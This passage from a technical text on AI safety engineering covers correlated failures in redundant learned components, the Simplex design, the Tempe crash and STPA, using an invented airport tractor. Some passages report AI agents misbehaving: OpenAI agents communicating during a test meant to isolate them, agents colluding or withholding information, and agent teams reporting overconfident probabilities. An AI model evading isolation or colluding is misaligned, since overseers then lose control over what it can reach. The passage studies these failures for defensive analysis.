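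A model by Eckhardt and Lee explains how this can happen without any copying. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version fails on input x, which is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. Two versions developed separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs met in use, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Here E is the average over inputs and Var(θ) is the variance in difficulty across inputs. The first term is the product of the two average failure rates. The second term is positive unless every input is equally hard, so keeping the teams apart is not enough to make their failures independent.

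The tractor's detector, which misses 1 person in 20,000 in the dry and 1 in 200 in the 1% of encounters that happen in rain, shows how large the second term can be. Suppose a second team develops a detector with the same two rates, and that within each kind of weather the misses are independent. Multiplying the overall rates gives about 1 shared miss in 100 million encounters. The correct calculation is

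0.99 × 0.00005² + 0.01 × 0.005² ≈ 0.00000025,

or 1 in 4 million, which is about 25 times as many. Almost all the shared misses happen in rain. In the worst case, every detector that a team could plausibly build finds everyone except people who crouch. If they make up 1 in 10,000 encounters, two detectors then miss 1 person in 10,000, just as one does, and so would ten.

Littlewood and Miller extended the analysis to versions developed by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities under the two methods, the chance that both versions fail is

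E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs. It is negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly, and the probability that both fail is then lower than the product of their individual failure probabilities. A backup should therefore be strong where the main channel is weak, even if it is weaker on average.

### Shared errors among learned components

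Nagao and Machida tested seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. They define *coverage* as the share of results that at least one detector gets right, and *certainty* as the share that all of them get right. Both missed objects and false reports count as errors. Coverage is the upper limit for any voting scheme, because voting cannot recover the right answer when every detector is wrong.

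FCOS and SSD, two detectors with different designs, had a coverage of 92.9%, so both were wrong in 7.1% of cases. Two detectors from the YOLO family were both wrong in 15.6%. Based on the published coverage and certainty, independent errors would have coincided in at most about 4% of cases for either pair. The rate of shared errors was therefore nearly twice that maximum for FCOS and SSD, and almost four times that maximum for the YOLO pair.

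Voting in practice also falls short of the coverage, because the voting rule has no information about which detector is right. With five different detectors, coverage rose from 80.6% to 95.6%. But mean average precision, a standard score that penalises both missed objects and false reports, rose only from 0.522 to 0.563 under the affirmative rule and fell to 0.410 under the unanimous rule.

Gao and colleagues measured how majority voting affects dangerous mistakes. They trained three image classifiers on the same set of German traffic signs and rated every possible confusion by severity. Mistaking a speed limit of 30 for one of 80 is severe, for example, while mistaking a pedestrian crossing for a school crossing is harmless. On about 6,300 test images, the three networks made 45, 20 and 17 severe errors. The majority vote also made 17, no better than the best network alone, and its overall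 accuracy was slightly lower.

A soft vote weighted by each network's safety record reduced severe errors from 17, for the best single network, to 11. This is the best result in the experiment, but the difference may be partly due to chance. Another result looks wrong. The best network had a weight of 0.573, more than the other two combined, so a weighted hard vote could never overrule it and should have made exactly the same errors. But Gao and colleagues report one fewer severe error for that vote than for the network, and accuracies that differ by a percentage point.

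Language models used as classifiers can share errors too. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, fine-tuned eight language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to judge whether financial news was positive, negative or neutral. Errors were correlated across more of these models than in a similar test with image classifiers, where strong correlations appeared mainly between closely related designs. Li and his co-workers suggest that the cause is the transformer architecture that all eight models share. This is plausible, but the models may also have learned from much of the same text, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The models and training sets were small, so the effect may differ in size in larger systems.

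### Shared errors in code written by models

Two other studies concern ordinary programs written by language models. The finished programs contain no learned components, but the results are still useful here because they show whether different models make the same mistakes when given the same instructions.

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used five agent systems and 23 models to write programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three given points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle.

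Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group failed 131 times. They regard this as strong evidence for N-version programming with coding agents.

Voting protects well against one team's blunder but poorly against a mistake that most teams would make, and the averages combine these two effects. One bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, but any two sound programs can outvote it. When two programs in a group shared the common mistake, voting barely helped. About a third of the groups failed at least once, and those groups averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419.

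*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. Majority votes among three programs achieved 43% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, and votes among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%.

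Groups of programs from a single model were still slightly more reliable in absolute terms, because reliability also depends on how good the individual programs are. With five programs, single-model groups passed every test for a problem 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed groups. A team should not replace a good component with a poor one just to make its channels different.

### What different kinds of diversity buy

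The tractor's designers can make the brake differ from the detector in training data, sensor, architecture or supplier. Each difference protects only against failures whose causes the two no longer share.

Different training data helps if one set fills gaps in the other. If neither supplier collected images of crouching people, both components may miss the mechanic beside the cart wheel. Labelling instructions matter just as the shared specification did in 1986. If both suppliers' instructions leave out people half hidden by carts, both components may overlook them, however different the images are.

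Components built from the same pre-trained network can also inherit its weaknesses, even if they later train on different data. Li, Sarna and Lin adapted the same set of pre-trained networks to four image tasks, and the networks that made more errors on one task tended to make more on the others. This shows that quality carries over from the original network, but not that its adapted versions fail on the same inputs, which is what matters for a backup.

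Using different types of sensor can keep one physical cause from making every channel fail, but adding sensors of the same type gives only part of this protection. In the simulator, Nagao and Machida fed one detector with images from several cameras mounted 30 to 60 centimetres apart. Three cameras raised coverage from 80.6% to 86.7%, while three different detectors on a single camera raised it to 93.2%. The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of extra cameras, because the test counted only objects visible from the central one. But a second camera beside the first would be exposed to the same rain and poor light. A laser scanner provides its own light, so dusk should not affect it much, although heavy rain can.

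Using different architectures gave the clearest benefit in the detector experiments. The benefit of using different suppliers is harder to judge, because competitors may use the same public dataset or pre-trained network. In the coding experiment, Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs in which both had failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in about 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems. The airport would learn more by asking each supplier for a list of its datasets, pre-trained networks, sensors and labelling rules than by checking that the suppliers are different companies.

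Every extra channel also needs maintenance, can raise false alarms, and may issue commands that conflict with another channel's.

### A simple channel that overrides a complex one

Designers can also choose a backup that works on a different principle. In the *Simplex* design, a complex component performs the task while a simple one, whose behaviour engineers can verify, monitors it and takes over before the system becomes unsafe. The tractor's emergency brake does not meet this standard because its classifier is itself learned.

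Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, develop the idea for self-driving cars. They start from an earlier design with two layers. The learned layer interprets the scene and drives. The safety layer groups laser measurements into obstacles by geometric rules, without any training. It cannot tell a person from a suitcase, but its designers can prove that it finds every obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

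y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.3 metres on the tractor. The safety layer is then certain to find a standing person 1.7 metres tall up to 70 metres away, but a mechanic crouching at 0.8 metres only up to 25 metres away. The tractor would have to drive slowly enough to stop within 25 metres. Objects lower than 0.3 metres have no guarantee at any distance.

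This earlier design can be too cautious. If the learned layer misses an obstacle, the safety layer may stop the car completely even when the obstacle is in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex is designed to avoid such stops by letting the layers exchange information in both directions. When the learned layer proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer first sends back the violated constraint so that the learned layer can propose another action. The safety layer brakes only if the new action is also unsafe, and it always has priority. It also uses the learned layer's lane boundaries to brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, release the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignore those further away.

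Safety standards normally forbid a verified layer to use unverified learned outputs, because an error could then spread into the layer that is supposed to catch it. Bansal and colleagues calculate the effect with three probabilities. Suppose that the learned lane detector and the learned obstacle detector are both wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error makes the car act wrongly, f₂ the same probability for the obstacle error, and f₃ the probability that the lane error corrupts the safety layer. The car then acts wrongly with probability

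- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ if it has only the learned layer,
- f₁ if it has the earlier, one-way safety layer,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ if the safety layer also uses the learned lanes.

With invented values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, these come to 55%, 10% and 19%. If only the obstacle detector is wrong, the probability is zero in both designs with a safety layer, provided that layer works as proved. Using the learned lanes therefore weakens the protection against a double error but not against a single obstacle error.

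Bansal and colleagues do not allow the safety layer to use any learned output that the obstacle detector also depends on. Suppose a learned program removes rain streaks from the image and accidentally erases a person. If both the detector and the safety layer used the cleaned image, that one error could cause both to miss the person. The probability of a wrong action would rise from zero to f₂ × g, where g is the probability that the cleaning error also corrupts the safety layer.

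Bansal and colleagues' own use of lane boundaries is open to a related objection. They count two functions as independent if neither feeds the other, but such functions can still fail from a common cause. In their test system, one network produces both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections from the same camera and laser data. Rain at dusk could make both wrong at once, and the new design protects less in that case. They reply that a car with wrong lane boundaries is in danger anyway, so neither design offers a guarantee there. That reply is reasonable for a motorway but less convincing for an airport apron, where a vehicle that drifts out of its lane may do no harm but one that ignores a mechanic can kill him.

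In a simulated test with a missed obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the version that uses lane boundaries finished seven of ten runs, compared with one of ten for the earlier design. The learned system alone finished all ten in about 10.5 seconds, while the lane-boundary version took about 15 seconds in the runs it finished. None of the three systems collided. When the missed obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned system alone collided in all ten runs, and both protected versions stopped every time. In a separate simulator, where the learned layer could revise its plan, the car got past such an obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

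Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence by themselves, since a system that collided in a quarter of its runs would have a more than 5% chance of the same result. The safety claim depends on the proof, which assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. People around parked aircraft can't be relied on to do either, so the designers would have to extend the proof to cover people who walk into the tractor's path.

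### Measuring dependence

For the tractor, the most useful measure is the brake's miss rate among people the detector has missed. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1 in 100 would require the brake to catch all of about 300 such people. Collecting 300 detector misses takes about 30 million hours of driving, which is as long as it would take to test the whole tractor directly. A backup channel therefore does not avoid the limits of testing unless the team has other reasons to believe that the two channels fail independently.

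Ruling out the worst case is much easier. If the brake missed 20% of these people, it would have less than a 5% chance of catching 14 in a row. The team can stage difficult encounters, keep the recordings in which the detector fails, and run the brake's classifier on them. The staged encounters need to include rain at dusk, because 14 catches in sunshine would not show how well the brake works in those conditions.

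A team can also count shared failures and compare them with the number expected under independence. Nogueira and colleagues use the formula

expected shared failures = F₁ × F₂ / T,

where F₁ and F₂ are the failures of the two versions in T tests. In a million encounters, the tractor's detector misses 100 people and the brake misses 10,000, so independence predicts one shared miss. If the brake misses 20% of the people the detector has missed, there are 20.

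The correlation coefficient, a more familiar measure, can be misleading when failures are this rare. Ron and colleagues use a version called φ, which is 1 when two programs fail on exactly the same inputs and about 0 when their failures are unrelated. For the tractor, 20 shared misses instead of one give a φ of only about 0.02. An engineer might dismiss that as negligible, even though the hazard is 20 times as frequent. Safety teams should therefore report the ratio of observed to expected shared failures, or how often the brake misses when the detector has missed.

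Repeating the comparison within each condition can show where the dependence comes from. If shared misses match the expected number both in dry daylight and in rain at dusk, the difference in difficulty between the two conditions explains the excess. In that case, the airport can lower the speed limit in rain at dusk or keep the tractors parked. If the excess remains within a condition, the components share something else. Nogueira and colleagues separated ordinary tests from edge cases for a similar reason and found strong dependence in both groups, with significant dependence in 66% of program pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases. For the tractor, the next step would be to check what the people both components missed have in common, such as a posture or a dark jacket, and whether both training sets lack it.

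## How several AI systems in one operation create new hazards

When the tractor's detector and brake both miss the same person, neither causes the other's error. Systems that exchange data, share equipment or work in the same place can also cause harm through their effects on one another. This can happen in at least four ways. One system may pass on an error without its uncertainty. Two systems may send conflicting commands to the same *actuator*, a part that moves something, such as a brake. One system may change the data or conditions that another depends on. Finally, designers may be wrong about what another system will do or can reach.

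### Errors that lose their uncertainty on the way

Suppose the airport puts a camera on a pole and has it send nearby tractors the position of anyone on the road. A tractor's own laser scanner places a mechanic 10 metres ahead, with a typical error of 0.1 metres. The pole camera is looking into low sun and places him 14 metres ahead, with a typical error of 2 metres. If the tractor's software receives both errors, it can weight each measurement by the inverse square of its error:

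distance = (10/0.1² + 14/2²) / (1/0.1² + 1/2²) ≈ 10.01 metres.

If the camera sends only the distance, the software has no basis for giving one measurement more weight than the other. A plain average gives 12 metres, so the tractor starts braking 2 metres too late. The camera may still meet its specification, which could allow an error of 2 metres in low sun, and the software averages the measurements as its developers intended.

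Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) warn in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that a system that disregards the uncertainty of its inputs will struggle when an uncertain input contradicts a very certain one. They also warn that a system that cannot report its own uncertainty makes every later decision harder.

They also consider *instability*, where a small change in a system's input causes a large change in its output. Their example is a signal that turns green above 50% and red below it, so it flickers when the value hovers around 50%. Two unstable systems in sequence may amplify the problem. *Hysteresis* can dampen it, for instance if the signal turns green at 55% and goes back to red only below 45%. The tractor's monitor works similarly, letting the tractor speed up again only after the score has stayed below the threshold for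 a full second.

Teams of *language-model agents*, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and exchange text, can also lose track of uncertainty. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams that had to estimate probabilities. In one case, Market 32, the agents worked in sequence, and the team committed to a confident probability even though the later agents had not checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

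If each of three agents is right 90% of the time when its input is correct, and any error makes the final result wrong, the team is right 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. But if the last agent reports only its confidence in its own step, the user sees a misleading 90%. Market 32 is one example of this problem, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

### Two systems and one brake

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. The road was dry and lit, and the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour with one operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timed record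 of what the driving system did.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
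| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The system tracked the woman until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the path-prediction software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It usually treated an object without a history as stationary. Once a label had lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would move as that kind of object normally does, so it expected a "vehicle" in the left lane to drive along that lane. Her past positions would have shown that she was walking across the road. This resembles the amplification that Larwood and colleagues describe, because the changing labels caused the software to lose information about her movement.

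At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system classified the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one that needed harder or more sudden braking than the system's limits allowed. Those limits were 7 metres per second squared for deceleration and 5 metres per second cubed for the rate at which deceleration increased. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had designed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert her during that time.

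After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

The one-second suppression of braking was probably not decisive by itself. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, with the limit on how quickly braking could build up still in place, it would have hit the woman at 30 to 35 miles an hour. A much earlier response was needed, which an attentive operator could have provided. The NTSB estimates that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin to brake. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked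 down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to decide which command had priority if both systems sent braking commands, such as one for full braking and one for a gentle slowdown.

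Both problems are interaction hazards because either could have caused trouble even if neither Uber's system nor Volvo's was faulty. Switching off the Volvo system removed both hazards, but it also removed a layer of protection that Uber's system did not fully replace.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at roughly the system's stated limit for pedestrians, 43 miles an hour. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, the Volvo either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

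Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system takes priority in different circumstances. The original incompatibility was therefore solvable with more engineering.

Uber also changed its own software. The new version keeps an object's past positions when its label changes and allows for pedestrians who cross anywhere. It no longer suppresses braking, brakes even if it can only soften a collision, and can increase braking up to four times as fast. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, this software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Each test car now carried two people, and a camera checked whether the one in the driver's seat was watching the road. Uber also limited testing to a one-mile loop and 25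 miles an hour.

The tractor could face a similar conflict halfway across an aircraft crossing. After an alarm there, its fallback may be to keep moving slowly. But if the emergency brake detects a loader just beyond the crossing, it commands a stop, which could leave the tractor in the path of an aircraft. Each command is reasonable for the danger it was designed to address.

### Models that change each other's data

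Two systems can also interact through training data, without exchanging messages or sharing equipment. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 intensive-care patients with the same warning signs, of whom 40 would die with ordinary care. Doctors treat the flagged patients more intensively and save 20 of those 40. The hospital's records now show 20 deaths among the 100 patients. Another model trained on these records will estimate that patients with these signs have a 20% risk of death, when their risk without the extra treatment is 40%.

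Akhil Vaid, of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, and colleagues simulated such effects with data on 130,000 critical care admissions (HealthDay, *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*, 2023). The data came from Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (OR Manager, *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*, 2023). They varied how often doctors acted on a prediction and how well the treatment worked.

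ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives results for three scenarios. Two use *specificity*, which here is the share of surviving patients the model correctly leaves unflagged.

- *Retraining:* The hospital uses a model that predicts deaths and then retrains it once. The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity.
- *One model after another:* The hospital first uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then creates a model that predicts deaths. The second model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity.
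- *Two models at once:* The hospital uses both models together. Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

In the first scenario, a model degrades the data for its own successor, but in the other two, the harm passes between models that predict different outcomes. The team developing the mortality model could do everything right and still get a worse model because another team had already introduced one for kidney injury.

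Some of the lost accuracy occurs because the models help patients. If a model predicts a death and doctors prevent it, the prediction counts as an error. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes such models as possible "victims of their own success". The danger comes later, when a retrained model stops flagging patients like those who survived only because an earlier model had flagged them. Retraining on recent records can create this danger because earlier predictions have altered those records, yet it is the obvious remedy for a model that seems to be getting worse. Vaid and colleagues found no method of updating that worked in every case, and their results suggest that hospitals need to track which patients a prediction affected.

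This early evidence comes from a simulation. It shows that one model can degrade another under plausible assumptions, but not that this has harmed patients. The ranges are also wide, and a hospital would rarely know in advance whether to expect a loss of 1%, which might never matter, or 28%, which could make a model useless.

### How the tractors end up on the staff walkway

The airport's scheduler also learns from records that another system changes. Each tractor's monitor raises one false alarm every ten hours, so a fleet of 100 tractors has about ten an hour. Suppose most of these alarms happen on one service road, where the low autumn sun shines into the cameras. Each alarm stops a tractor until the supervisor releases it two minutes later, and the tractors behind it have to wait.

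The trip along this road used to take 6 minutes, but the stops and queues raise the average to 6 minutes 30 seconds. Another route, along a staff walkway beside the terminal, takes 6 minutes 15 seconds. The walkway route is within the ODD because the airport occasionally needs tractors to make deliveries there.

After each trip, the scheduler updates its estimate by combining 80% of the old value with 20% of the latest travel time. If every trip now takes the new average, the estimate after n trips is

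390 − 30 × 0.8ⁿ seconds.

After the fourth trip, it passes 375 seconds, the time for the walkway route. From then on, the scheduler sends tractors along the walkway. The scheduler has no data about pedestrians, and its developers designed it only to find the fastest route.

On the walkway, each tractor meets a person in its path 0.5 times an hour instead of 0.1. The detector still misses 1 person in 10,000 and the monitor still catches 90% of those misses. The rate at which a tractor drives at an undetected person is therefore

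0.5 × 1/10,000 × 0.1 = 0.000005 times an hour,

compared with 0.000001 before. The hazard is five times as frequent, although no component has failed or become less accurate. To meet the target of 0.0000001, the emergency brake now has to stop the tractor in 49 out of 50 of the remaining cases, instead of nine out of ten.

The real increase could be larger. The detector's miss rate might rise, because people on a walkway often walk in groups and hide one another from the camera, and the detector's test encounters came mostly from service roads. Staff who are used to having the walkway to themselves may also not look out for tractors.

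The tractors may also keep using the walkway after the false alarms stop. The scheduler learns a road's travel time only from tractors that use it, so once they have all moved to the walkway, no new trips correct the estimate for the service road. When the sun is higher in spring and the false alarms end, the scheduler still has the slow autumn estimate and keeps sending tractors past the staff entrance.

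The monitor's supplier chose a cautious threshold, the scheduler finds the fastest route as promised, and the detector meets its specification. However, the original analysis treated the rate of 0.1 encounters an hour as a fixed property of the airport, but it also depended on the scheduler's choice of route.

### Wrong assumptions about other systems

The Tempe crash also involved a false assumption in Uber's design, that the operator would notice an emergency without an alert. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting the failures of automation that seldom fails. Good performance on earlier trips therefore made the assumption less likely to hold. Uber made it even less likely to hold about five months before the crash, when it went from two operators in each car to one.

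Larwood and colleagues describe a similar problem in an invented air traffic system. When an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, software recommends where to fit it into the landing sequence. The controller is meant to weigh this advice against their own plan, but the advice may keep changing, or a busy controller may not understand it. After this happens several times, the controller may ignore the software even when it is right (*disuse*) or accept its advice without understanding it (*misuse*). Larwood and colleagues recommend, among other things, watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept advice. They have not tested the method on a real system.

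Machines can also invalidate assumptions made about each other. Suppose the tractor's planner learned to handle junctions from recordings in which human drivers usually went first if the tractor waited. Two driverless tractors with the same planner may then each wait for the other to go. If they meet beside an aircraft crossing, their carts can block it. A test with human drivers would not have revealed this problem.

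Assumptions about what a system can reach are just as important. If engineers believe two systems can't affect each other, they have a reason to leave that pair out of the hazard analysis. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during a test in which they were supposed to be isolated.

One system can affect another through ordinary shared data. Suppose the airport's scheduler sends a tractor only a destination, but also stores travel times in the same map that the planner uses for speed limits. If the scheduler mistakenly overwrote a limit of 5 with 25, the tractor would drive too fast past parked aircraft, even though the airport might have described the scheduler as unable to control the tractor's movements.

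### Failures in teams of language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents are useful for studying interactions because their messages are usually in plain language researchers can read. A developer typically gives each agent a role, such as programmer or tester, and lets the agents exchange messages until they finish the task. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks for building such teams and classified their failures with six expert annotators. The researchers found that teams often performed little better than a single agent.

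Their data cover 1,642 recorded runs, and failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. These rates come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and say little about current ones. The classification is likely to last longer. It has 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

- *System design:* for example, an agent disregards the task's requirements, repeats finished steps or does not recognise when to stop.
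- *Misalignment between agents:* an agent withholds information, ignores what another has told it, or guesses when it should ask for clarification.
- *Verification of the task:* the team stops too early, or checks its result badly or not at all.

System design accounted for the largest share of the failures. Many of these design faults could also occur in a single agent, so when a team of agents fails, their interaction is not necessarily the cause.

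*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) classifies failures by the agents' incentives. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to coordinate. In *conflict*, they have different goals and harm one another or people nearby. In *collusion*, they cooperate in a way that people outside the group do not want. The report also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely, including unequal information, effects that spread through a network, and dynamics that destabilise a group.

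Nearly everything that Cemri and colleagues describe would count as miscoordination, because the agents in each team worked for one user on one task. These teams had little occasion for conflict or collusion, so the findings don't show that either is rare. The tasks were also self-contained, so the records would not have shown a slow feedback loop like the one at the airport. Hammond and colleagues allow for such loops under destabilising dynamics, but their report covers so many possibilities that readers cannot tell from it which are common.

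For the tractors, the classification by Cemri and colleagues is more useful for checking individual messages, such as one that gives a distance without its error. Incentives matter more once several companies operate at the same airport. If two airlines each have a scheduler that prioritizes its own carts, both may send their tractors down the same quick road and block it. Better communication might not help, because each scheduler is doing what its airline wants.

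Neither classification directly covers how agents influence each other's opinions. In Market 66, another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*, the agents criticised one another's answers. A minority had the correct signal, but pressure to agree suppressed it. In a third case, Market 92, the agents drifted towards a middle value. Discussion can therefore create the shared errors that make backup channels less useful, even among agents that began with different views. The paper classifies Market 66 as a breakdown in communication, using the categories of Cemri and colleagues, but finds no single entry that fits Market 92.

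*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies this kind of problem in more detail. A failure can have several labels because several causes may act together. The classification draws on multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer, which makes it hard to tell causes of failure from habits that also appear in successful discussions. If agents gave way to the majority in 60% of failed discussions, that would suggest a cause only if they did so less often in successful ones. The paper acknowledges that its design misses problems in runs that ended correctly, and warns developers against using the classification to add superficial monitoring that makes an unreliable system look trustworthy.

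## Finding interaction hazards before deployment

Every component in the walkway example would pass its own supplier's tests, so the airport has to analyse the components together to find the hazard before the tractors start work.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a harmless case of the same kind. A rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When ferries carried the parked cars, the devices detected movement and disabled the cars. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived, even though the devices and the ferries had both worked as designed.

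### Why checking each component is not enough

Engineers traditionally divide a system into parts, study each part alone and combine the results. This works well for some properties, such as weight, which can be found by weighing the parts and adding them up. According to Leveson and Thomas, the approach is sound only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops between them, and if analysts can study the interactions two at a time.

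The tractors meet none of these conditions. For example, the scheduler's route choices affect the travel times it learns from. The loop that leads to the walkway runs through the monitor, the supervisor and the scheduler, so an analyst who looks at any two of them sees only part of it.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method that starts from the whole system and treats safety as a control problem. A controller is any person or program that gives commands to achieve a goal. The analyst looks for commands that could put the system in a hazardous state, then asks why a controller might give them.

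### Losses and hazards

The team first lists the losses that the people involved would find unacceptable. For the airport, these might be an injury or death, damage to an aircraft, and a delayed flight. It then identifies the hazards that could lead to them:

- *H1:* A moving tractor is closer to a person in its path than its stopping distance.
- *H2:* A tractor stands where an aircraft or fire engine has to pass.

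Both describe the state of the whole operation. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing possible causes, such as "brake failure", as hazards. A team that starts from brake failure may overlook other ways a tractor can get too close to someone. They also suggest listing only about seven to ten hazards. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as that a tractor must always be able to stop before it reaches a person.

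The team also has to decide what counts as part of the system. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers can at least partly control. For the tractor's manufacturer, that may leave out the scheduler and the supervisor's instructions. The airport can change both, so it is better placed to do this analysis or hire someone to do it.

### The control structure

Next, the team draws a *control structure*, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. As a list, the tractor's looks like this:

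- *Supervisor:* stops tractors and releases them after an alarm. Receives the alarms and pictures from the tractor's camera.
- *Scheduler:* gives each tractor a destination and a route. Receives the travel time of each finished trip.
- *Planner:* sets the tractor's speed and steering. Receives the route, the detector's reports of people and the monitor's score.
- *Emergency brake:* commands a full stop. Receives the output of its own classifier.
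- *Wheels, steering and brakes:* carry out commands from the planner and the emergency brake. Return the tractor's speed and position.

Drawing the structure can be enough to expose a flaw. Here, the planner and the emergency brake both command the same brakes, but neither receives the other's commands. The scheduler chooses routes without information about where people walk. The detector has some of that information but passes it only to the planner.

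Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that the diagram does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how fire might spread between them. The two radars on the car in the Tempe crash could interfere with each other without exchanging any command or feedback, so the diagram might not have revealed the problem.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

In the third step, the team considers four ways each command could lead to a hazard. The table gives one example of each.

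| The command is | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The emergency brake does not command a stop when a person is within the stopping distance | H1 |
| Given when it should not be | The scheduler sends a tractor along the staff walkway while people are using it | H1 |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The supervisor releases a tractor before the person in front of it has moved away | H1 |
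| Too long or too short | The emergency brake holds a tractor on an aircraft crossing after the person ahead has left | H2 |

Every entry has to include the actual circumstances, because a stop that is right on a service road may be wrong on a crossing. If the supervisor believes the person has moved away, that belief is a possible cause of the early release and belongs in the next step.

In STPA, the team considers the worst case, so it keeps a command on the list even if a safeguard might prevent the harm. The planner's failure to slow down for a person stays on the list even though the emergency brake may stop the tractor, because the braking system may fail to detect the same person.

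Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete. They put a command that is too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction in the category of commands given when they should not be. But this completeness covers only the form of the command. An analyst who never thinks of people on the walkway can fill in all four categories for the scheduler and still miss the hazard.

### From the walkway to the missing feedback

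In the last step, the team works backwards from each unsafe command to its causes. The controller may have broken down, its decision rule may be flawed, or another controller may have given it an unsafe command. The first controller's *process model*, the information it holds about the system and its surroundings, may also be wrong.

Leveson and Thomas give an example from an aircraft's automatic brakes. While the anti-skid function is working, the measured wheel speed may briefly drop to zero. If the brake controller then registers the aircraft as stopped, it does not brake, and the aircraft keeps rolling down the runway. The team must also consider what might stop a correct command from taking effect, such as a wiring fault or a conflicting command from another controller.

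For the walkway, the team can trace the causes as follows:

1. The scheduler sends tractors along the walkway while people are using it.
2. It does so because its estimated travel time for the service road has risen above that for the walkway.
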